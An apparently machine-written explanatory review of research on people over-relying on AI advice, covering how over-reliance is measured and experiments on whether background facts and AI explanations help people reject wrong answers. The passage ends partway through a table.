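# Background Information and Explanations as a Remedy for Over-Reliance on AI Advice, and Their Cognitive Cost

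## What is over-reliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting it when it is wrong. Lawyers over-relied on a chatbot when they filed a court brief with six case citations it had made up, and programmers over-rely when they accept suggested code that has a security hole. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and stress that over-reliance is usually unintentional.

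The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. If a person sees ten wrong answers and accepts six, over-reliance is 60%. The share the person rejects, here 40%, is the error-catch rate.

Some authors define over-reliance differently. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting a larger share of the AI's advice than is correct. On that definition, someone who accepts seven of an AI's ten answers, when seven of the ten are correct, does not over-rely, even if they accept all three wrong ones. Counting how many wrong answers a person accepts avoids this problem.

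Counting how often people accept wrong answers can penalise sensible decisions, a problem that Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu describe in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, drawing on the researchers Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure is sensible to take the AI's answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore also judge the person's strategy by the results they could expect beforehand. This is fair when assigning blame, but it matters less when testing a remedy, because the extra material is meant to help people recognise the particular answer that is wrong, and only a count of particular answers can show whether they did.

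### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust, following earlier work on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation that looks wrong. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

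A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of the AI errors people accept. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used subjective ratings. They note that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, and that the rating doesn't show whether those people would have noticed an error.

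### The standard experiment

Researchers start with questions whose answers they know. They choose a set of answers with a known share of wrong ones, either collected from an AI system or written by the researchers and presented as the AI's. Participants see the answers one at a time and accept or reject each. The researchers randomly assign participants to groups that see different material with the answers. For example, one group may see only the answers, while another also sees explanations. If the groups differ in how many wrong answers they accept by more than chance would produce, the material is the likely cause.

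In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) closely followed this design in an experiment on missing background facts. Each participant judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and rated their confidence in each judgment on a five-point scale. The researchers told all participants that the AI was 70% accurate. For relevant background, they used the supporting paragraphs paired with each question in an existing dataset, so that errors in automatic search would not affect the test of whether such passages help.

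Designs like this have limits that affect every later result. With three wrong answers per person, an individual's error-catch rate can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, so only group averages are informative. Goyal and colleagues had 95 usable participants in four groups, so each group's over-reliance figure is based on roughly 70 judgments of wrong answers. Researchers also choose the share of errors. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate but selected its answers so that half of those shown were wrong. This gives more errors to study, but it means that overall accuracy in the experiment can't be used to predict accuracy in daily use. Participants are also mostly lay people. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, novices or crowd workers made the judgments, often on tasks unrelated to anything they know about.

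*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all the studies it reviews measure reliance, but few measure skepticism. When a group given extra material catches more errors, researchers have usually inferred, rather than measured, that its members checked more carefully.

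### Answering first, then revising

Recording only whether people accept or reject the AI's advice doesn't show whether the advice changed their answers. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have dropped a right one because of the advice, or may have already believed the wrong one. To tell these cases apart, many researchers have participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then revise their answer if they wish. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people.

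Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on it. Both leave out the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer agree.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

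In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people accept correct advice, but they did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. Average trust barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in reliance.

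Relative self-reliance is easy to confuse with the error-catch rate. Suppose an AI gives a person wrong answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The person had the right answer beforehand on four of them and keeps it on three, so relative self-reliance is three out of four, or 75%. If the person also goes along with the AI on the six mistakes they shared, the error-catch rate is three out of ten, or 30%. Schemmer's measures exclude those six shared mistakes. This is a drawback for studying added facts, which are provided in large part to expose mistakes the reader would otherwise share.

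The two-step design may also change the behaviour it records. People who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept relative AI reliance low in their experiment. Earlier research they cite suggests that answering alone first can reduce over-reliance. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer before forming their own. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the two-step design, some alongside the simpler one.

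### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Many studies report one figure, the share of final judgments that are correct. A judgment is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and Schoeffer and colleagues write final accuracy as the sum of those two parts. In terms of the rates defined above:

overall accuracy = (share of right answers × acceptance of right answers) + (share of wrong answers × error-catch rate)

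An invented example shows what the sum can hide. Two groups each judge the same mix of 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group sees only the answers, and the other also sees a fluent explanation with them.

| | Answers alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers rejected (error-catch rate) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
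| Overall accuracy | 76% | 76% |

Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the error-catch rate has halved. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. If the answers are drug doses, the harm from accepting four more wrong answers may far outweigh the benefit of accepting four more right ones.

As an AI system gets more accurate, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of over-reliance, and for a good system it barely reflects over-reliance at all. If 95 answers in 100 are right and people catch 20% of the errors instead of 40%, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, and accepting one more right answer offsets that loss.

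*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a milder version of the same pattern. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But correct rejection of wrong advice did not improve. It was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A reader who saw only the overall gain might conclude that explanations had helped people spot errors.

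The error-catch rate can also mislead when reported alone, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. If extra material makes people reject more wrong answers and equally many more right ones, it has made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Studies therefore need to report the error-catch rate together with how often people accept right answers.

### Doing better together than apart

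Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. By the formula above, the pair beats the AI only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI is right 90 times in 100 and the person rejects five of the ten wrong answers, they can reject at most four of the 90 right answers for the pair to still beat the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and code the papers. It found a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations, although the combinations beat humans working alone by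 0.53.

That last figure, the gain over humans alone, is weak evidence about over-reliance, because a person working with an AI that outperforms them can beat their own unaided score by accepting all its advice. The gain was larger in experiments where the AI was stronger, and also in those where it gave an explanation. These comparisons were reported as exploratory, and the link with explanations may equally reflect better judgment or a greater tendency to accept advice whether or not it was correct.

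All these measures require an answer that is entirely right or wrong and a moment when the person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots often lack both, since a reply may be partly right and its influence may build up over many turns. For such cases, they suggest measures such as how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user opens the sources. The simple count still works for factual questions, and the few studies of reliance on language models that they discuss mostly use true-or-false judgments of factual statements.

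### What designers can add to an answer

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing information by asking which non-Swedish actress starred in the film "The Light Between Oceans". The AI retrieves a passage about the film and answers "Alicia Vikander", who starred in it but is Swedish. Rachel Weisz, who is also in the cast, fits the question. The table shows the kinds of material a designer could present with the wrong answer. The wording of the confidence score, the explanation and the reasoning trace is invented.

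| Material | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The AI's own conclusion | "Alicia Vikander" |
| Confidence score | The AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right | "85% confident" |
| Evidence | Text from sources, without the AI's argument | The passage about the film and its cast |
| Background information | Facts a person needs in order to judge the answer and does not find in the answer or its main source | "Vikander is a Swedish actress" |
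| Explanation | The AI's stated reasons, in prose or as highlighted features | "Vikander has a leading role in the film" |
| Reasoning trace | The visible steps by which a language model reaches its answer | "The film stars Vikander and Weisz. The question asks for one actress. Vikander has the larger part. Answer: Vikander." |

The pieces differ in how easily they let a reader see that the answer is wrong. The passage about the film is accurate, but it makes the wrong answer look better because it lists Vikander in the cast. The explanation is also true, but irrelevant. The background sentence directly contradicts the answer. The trace contains the mistake, since no step deals with nationality, but a reader has to notice that this step is missing.

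Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process by which the model reached its decision. A reasoning trace may not match the model's internal computation either. A reader who checks the stated reasons and finds no fault in them may therefore have learned little about how the model reached its decision.

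Background information and explanations are added in the hope that people who can see what an answer depends on will reject wrong answers and accept right ones. But reading this material adds to the time and mental effort of checking an answer, and to cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. If there is too much to read, people may stop checking and accept whatever the AI concluded.

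## Does supplying missing background facts help people catch wrong answers?

Supplying missing background facts probably helps people catch wrong answers, but the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment. Goyal and colleagues found that people accepted 61% of an AI's wrong answers when they lacked a fact needed to check them, and 47% when the researchers supplied that fact. Acceptance of right answers stayed at about 88%. The benefit depended on supplying the right fact, because background that was merely on topic led people to reject many right answers.

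### How the experiment worked

The questions came from HotpotQA, a public dataset of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia paragraphs. Goyal and colleagues kept those that need exactly two. Every participant saw the paragraph containing the correct answer beside the AI's answer. The researchers used the other paragraph, which contains the fact linking the question to the correct answer, as the background information. The dataset's human annotators had marked which paragraphs each question needs, so the researchers knew the two together were enough to answer it.

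One question asks which actor first appeared in the Blackadder episode "The Foretelling" and also played Captain Darling in the series. The paragraph about the episode names Rowan Atkinson, Tony Robinson and Tim McInnerny. The AI answered Atkinson, but the right answer is McInnerny. The paragraph doesn't mention Captain Darling, so a reader who has never seen the programme can't tell that the AI is wrong. The background paragraph is a short biography of McInnerny that lists the role. The reader has to notice that it supports a different name, because it doesn't contradict the AI outright, as "Vikander is a Swedish actress" does.

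The answers came from a version of BERT, a small language model by current standards, that copies a phrase from a passage. It answered about 76% of HotpotQA questions correctly whether or not it had the second paragraph, presumably because it could use shortcuts or facts from its training.

Goyal and colleagues then kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the background paragraph, so its wrong answers were ones it gave even with the missing fact in its input. This makes the test more realistic, because a system that could find the fact would normally give it to the model first, and the reader would see only the errors that remained. They also kept only answers to which the model assigned a confidence between 0.55 and 0.65, reasoning that a model could decline to answer below that range and that people might not need to check answers above it. The results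 may not apply to errors that a model makes with high confidence.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which saw:

- no background
- the relevant background paragraph with every question
- the relevant paragraph, with the key sentences highlighted in both paragraphs
- a mix, in which each question had an even chance of coming with the relevant paragraph or with one that was on topic but no help in answering it.

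For the Blackadder question, the on-topic paragraph was a biography of Rowan Atkinson that described his part in the series but didn't mention Captain Darling.

### What background changed

| Background | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 88% | 73% |
| Relevant | 47% | 88% | 77% |
| Mixed group, relevant paragraph | 53% | 93% | 78% |
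| Mixed group, on-topic paragraph | 60% | 74% | 65% |

Even without background, people accepted far fewer wrong answers than right ones, so they must have caught some errors from their own knowledge or because an answer looked odd. But 61% is still high for people who mostly had no means of checking. One participant noticed that a question asked about two games while the article covered only one, but still chose "certain", reasoning that the AI was right most of the time. Someone who can't check an answer but knows the AI is 70% accurate can reasonably accept it, but not be certain of it.

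Relevant background lowered over-reliance without making people reject more right answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test of several other remedies, including highlighting a language model's most uncertain words, in which less over-reliance came with more under-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed a 400-person test of such remedies and concluded that the remedies generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

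Overall accuracy was 73% without background and 77% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The difference was small because only 30% of the AI's answers were wrong, and a 14-point improvement on those adds only about four points to the total. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, so both groups did better than the AI alone. This doesn't establish complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without the AI.

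### Why a supplied fact helps, and why it often fails

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, offer a possible reason for the improvement. They split questions of this kind into steps and had 40 crowd workers do each step without AI advice. When the workers were given the separate facts and only had to combine them, they were right 97% of the time and took about nine seconds. They were much worse at telling whether a question needed one fact or several. Even after working through many examples, they were right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

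A reader who doesn't notice that the question about "The Light Between Oceans" depends on nationality has no reason to look up where Alicia Vikander comes from. A background paragraph about her supplies that fact, and most people can then do the rest of the reasoning. This explanation fits the result, but it is an inference, because Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge an AI's answer.

It is harder to explain why people with the relevant paragraph still accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Goyal and colleagues tested whether people were missing the important sentences by highlighting them, but acceptance of wrong answers barely changed (46% with highlights, 47% without). In an earlier version of the study, *Background Explanations Reduce Users' Over-reliance on AI*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues suggest that the passages were too short for highlights to save much reading. That is plausible,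 but it also implies that finding the important sentences wasn't the main difficulty.

Many participants may also never have tried to work out the answer themselves. The crowd workers in Su and colleagues' study had to, and they answered 80% of the full questions correctly from 10 to 20 paragraphs of mostly irrelevant text. The two figures come from different datasets and tasks, and Goyal and colleagues' wrong answers may have come from unusually hard questions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people often had the information they needed to reject a wrong answer but didn't use it. If so, better background would fix only part of the problem.

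### More confidence, including in mistakes

With background information, people's average confidence rose from 4.05 to 4.49 on the five-point scale for correct judgments and from 3.55 to 3.89 for mistaken ones. People who are surer of their mistakes are less likely to look for a second source or ask a colleague, so their added confidence could cancel some of the benefit when errors can still be corrected later.

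For mistaken judgments, the rise in confidence had a p-value of 0.03, which misses the 0.01 threshold that Goyal and colleagues had set to allow for multiple comparisons, although they describe the rise as significant. So the evidence that background makes people overconfident is weaker than the evidence that it helps them catch errors.

Part of the rise may also have occurred because background mainly prevented mistakes that people were already unsure about. That would raise the average confidence of the remaining mistakes even if nobody had become more confident. This can't easily explain the whole increase. On the published figures, people made about 2.7 mistakes per ten answers without background and 2.3 with it, and the prevented mistakes would need to have had an average confidence of about 1.7 to account for all of it. Confidence in correct judgments also rose, which suggests that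 having more to read made people surer in general.

Confidence was still at least as good a guide to whether people were right, though. The gap between their confidence in correct and in mistaken judgments grew slightly when they were given background, from 0.50 to 0.60 points. But people who said they were certain could still be wrong. The rise in confidence isn't unique to background, since *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also reports higher confidence after people had used a language model's advice inappropriately.

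### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The main result, the fall from 61% to 47%, has a reported p-value of 0.01, meaning that if background made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred such experiments. The reported value equals the researchers' corrected threshold for significance, so the result is borderline.

This is more worrying because the groups are small. With about 70 judgments of wrong answers per group, a simple test comparing 61% with 47% gives a p-value of about 0.09, which doesn't meet even the usual threshold of 0.05.

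The earlier version of the study appears to explain the discrepancy. It had no mixed group, but it did have a group that saw highlights without background. Goyal and colleagues combined the two groups without background and compared them with the two that had it, which gives about 140 judgments of wrong answers on each side. They reported the same 61% and 47%, standard errors and p-value as in the later paper, so the main comparison seems to rest on that larger number of judgments. Combining the groups is defensible because highlights made no measurable difference, and with twice the data, the same gap is much less likely to be due to chance.

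How many judgments would a researcher need to test the effect properly? The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ (0.61 − 0.47)² ≈ 195

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much individual judgments vary, and the divisor is the square of the 14-point difference. If each person judges three wrong answers, 195 judgments requires 65 people per group. A stricter threshold of 0.01 raises this to about 290 judgments, or 97 people per group.

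By the same formula, a study with 70 judgments per group has less than a 40% chance of detecting a real 14-point drop at the 0.05 threshold, and one with 140 has about a 66% chance. Even with the groups combined, the data are compatible with a true drop of about 3 to 25 points. Small studies that just reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have passed the threshold. A repeat of the experiment would therefore probably find a drop of less than 14 points.

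The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but three judgments by the same person are not. Some people accept nearly everything, so their second and third judgments add less information than a new person's would. If each person's judgments had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 195 would become about 270. Goyal and colleagues reran their analysis with a model that allows for differences between participants and report that the effect remained. They also used each question only once per group, so a few odd questions can't have produced the result.

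Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger sample. The closest support comes from *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), which used a different task. People without lending experience invested money in a simulated peer-to-peer loan market with the help of an AI assistant, and some of them also had access to knowledge that expert investors had identified as relevant. Those with access relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their overall investing performance did not improve. Goyal and colleagues also found less reliance on wrong advice and no clear overall gain, although general knowledge of lending differs from a single fact that settles one question.

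### When software has to find the background

In their main comparison, Goyal and colleagues took the background from the dataset, which avoided search errors. A deployed system must find the paragraph a reader needs without that help, and will sometimes pick the wrong one.

The mixed group accepted 93% of right answers when the paragraph was relevant, but 74% when it was merely on topic. The group without any background accepted about 88%, so an unhelpful paragraph seems to have been worse than none. One question, which asks for a song featured in a film starring Jon Voight, suggests why. The AI correctly named a song from "Midnight Cowboy", but the unhelpful paragraph describes another Jon Voight film. A reader could easily conclude that the AI had confused the two films and reject a correct answer.

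The mixed group accepted 53% of wrong answers when they came with relevant paragraphs and 60% when they came with on-topic ones. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), which isn't surprising with only about 35 judgments for each kind of paragraph.

Accuracy was 78% with a relevant paragraph, 65% with an on-topic one and 73% with none, so a search tool would have to find the relevant paragraph for roughly 62% of questions just to match showing no background. The groups were small, so the true break-even point could be well above or below that. An appendix to the paper puts accuracy without background at 78%, but the confidence ratings beside it match those of the group with background, so the researchers probably compared the wrong group.

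Finding the relevant paragraph is also hard, because searching for the AI's answer doesn't always turn it up. A search for "Alicia Vikander" would return her biography, which exposes the mistake, but a search for "Rowan Atkinson" would return his biography, which is the unhelpful paragraph from the experiment. To find the useful paragraph, software would have to work out that the question depends on who played Captain Darling, and a system that could do that reliably would often have answered the question correctly itself.

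Experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer little direct evidence on whether automatically supplying background facts helps people catch wrong answers. Researchers have tested related material, such as the sources and explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), but a source linked to an answer may not contain the fact the reader is missing.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of automatic retrieval. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation, and 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs that software had selected from it by matching words in the AI's answer. These paragraphs came from the same article as the answer, so they were evidence rather than missing background.

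Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% with the full article and 83% with the selected paragraphs. But the published averages imply that people with the selected paragraphs accepted fewer right answers (about 84%, compared with 91% for people with the full article) and fewer wrong ones (about 19%, compared with 26%). They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right from wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to reject an answer when the paragraphs are not enough to confirm it. This would also explain why people in Goyal and colleagues' mixed group rejected right answers.

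A language model could also write the background. This would avoid some of the problems of search, since the model could state one short fact instead of showing a whole paragraph, but the fact might be false. Goyal and colleagues used only Wikipedia paragraphs that were meant to be accurate, so their results don't show how people respond to false background, which remains largely untested.

### How Microsoft's guidance uses the result

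Despite the thin evidence, the idea has already reached product designers. Passi and colleagues included "background explanations" in their 2024 research synthesis for Microsoft, citing the fall from 61% to 47%. Microsoft then added the technique to its toolkit for designing AI products (*Background explanations*, 2025). There, the company warns designers that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and tells them to test these remedies with their system's actual users.

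The guidance differs from the experiment in two details. Microsoft describes background as information from outside the AI's training data, whereas Goyal and colleagues meant information outside the text that the model had been given for the question. They had chosen a model that could draw on facts from its training. The difference matters because a designer should look for facts that the reader can't see, whether or not the model has learned them. Passi and colleagues also write that background can raise people's confidence even when the background is incorrect, but in the experiment it raised confidence even when people's judgments were incorrect.

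The warning to test is sound, especially because most products make fewer errors than the AI in the experiment. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product teams that cites Goyal and colleagues' paper, notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. Participants in the experiment knew that about three answers in ten would be wrong, which gave them a good reason to read the background. At that error rate, a 14-point improvement means catching one extra error in every 24 answers. If the same improvement held for an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, people would have to read background for about 360 answers to catch one more error, and they might well stop long before that.

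## Do the AI's own explanations help people reject wrong answers?

In most experiments, people who read an AI's explanations accept more of its right answers but catch no more of its mistakes, and in some they catch fewer. The main exception is a small 2026 experiment with logic questions, in which explanations helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### How explanations came to look useful

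By 2020, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People working with a much better AI can raise their accuracy just by accepting more of its advice.

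Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they couldn't earn it by accepting all the AI's advice.

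One group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that most influenced the AI or a phrase that a researcher had chosen by hand. For the LSAT, software couldn't yet write usable explanations, so the researchers condensed short arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote their own for wrong answers, in the same tone and at the same length.

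People who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score did better on all three tasks than people working alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations had no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score and 88% when highlights were added. Highlights chosen by hand did no better than the AI's own, so poor explanations probably weren't the main problem.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their average accuracy didn't change. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then accepted less of the low-confidence advice, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

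On the book reviews, by contrast, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people with only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes came to rely on it less. If so, explanations are most dangerous when readers cannot tell for themselves that an answer is wrong.

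### Fluent explanations from language models

Highlighted words are a crude explanation compared with a language model's prose. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such prose helps people check facts. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. For each claim, GPT-3.5, then used in ChatGPT, received ten Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a short paragraph with a verdict and its reasons. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

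At first sight, the explanations worked as well as the source text and were much quicker to use. People were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the ten paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But the results look very different once they are split by whether the model's explanation had reached the right verdict:

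| What people saw, besides the claim | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Each claim was either true or false, so rejecting a wrong verdict meant giving the right answer. People who saw an explanation therefore caught 35% of the AI's errors. They would have done better on those claims with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a difference. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 78% overall, four points more than people who read the explanations and judged for themselves.

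Adding the Wikipedia paragraphs to the explanation didn't reliably help people catch the AI's wrong answers. The share they caught rose from 35% to 43%, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read both the paragraphs and the explanation.

Another group saw arguments the model wrote both for and against each claim, without a single verdict. This removed most of the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit of right ones, because the model could write a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time wins list, when he was fifth. The model's supporting argument repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia.

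The experiment was small, with 16 people in each group, so each figure in the right-hand column is based on about 70 judgments. A more serious limitation is that no group saw the verdict without the explanation, so some of the fall from 49% to 35% may be due to the wrong verdict alone.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

The 308-person experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* avoids this problem. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many. Half of the answers came with an explanation and half came with three links to sources, in every combination. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked it why those answers were correct.

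| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The overall level of acceptance is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the rows can still usefully be compared with each other.

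Explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over answers with and without sources. Participants made about 600 judgments of wrong answers with explanations and about 600 without. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the increase in over-reliance is unlikely to be due to chance. This evidence is stronger than that from the earlier experiments because every participant saw answers both with and without explanations.

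Links to sources had the opposite effect, lowering acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but most of that benefit disappeared when an explanation was also present. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources chatbots provide.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they caught the error 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for part of that gap. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger experiment. People may check more when they know a researcher is watching.

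Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

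That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but it depends on only three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. It does agree with what Si and colleagues found when they asked people how they reached their judgments. Among people who had only the explanation and still caught the error, 41% had noticed that the explanation contradicted its own verdict. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, yet seven in ten people accepted Theta's contradictory answers.

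### Better averages without better judgment

The problem persists with newer models. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but didn't help people reject wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

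Average accuracy nevertheless improved, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. The change in percentage points was:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9

The first term is the gain from accepting more of the right advice, and the second is the loss from rejecting slightly less of the wrong advice. If the AI had been right only a third of the time, the same two changes would have cancelled out. The improvement therefore depended on how often the AI was right, and it didn't require participants to get better at judging individual recommendations. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but the most accurate group reached only 67%.

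Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based only on the car's photographs and the other only on its specifications. When the two agreed, people who saw them rejected 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the combined advice. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had selected the cars so that it was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. When the two verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference to how many errors people caught, even though the disagreement might have served as a warning.

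### When explanations did help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got opposite results from two kinds of puzzle. They measured error recovery, which means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one. Error recovery can be lower than the error-catch rate because the puzzles had several options, so a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Each participant saw ten AI answers, six right and four wrong, and each group had 20 people.

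The first kind of task was a visual puzzle in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. People who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors, while people who saw the AI's probability for every option recovered from 37.5%. The differences among the four groups that had AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this result is not strong evidence for replacing explanations with probabilities.

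The two groups also used different AIs. One group got answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the other got answers and probabilities from a network trained specifically on such puzzles. One system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

In a smaller study, 27 people solved similar puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, either in prose or as a map of the parts of the picture that most affected the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The explanations seem to have made people more confident but not more accurate, although a study this small could miss a modest benefit.

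The second kind of puzzle was LSAT questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5:

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
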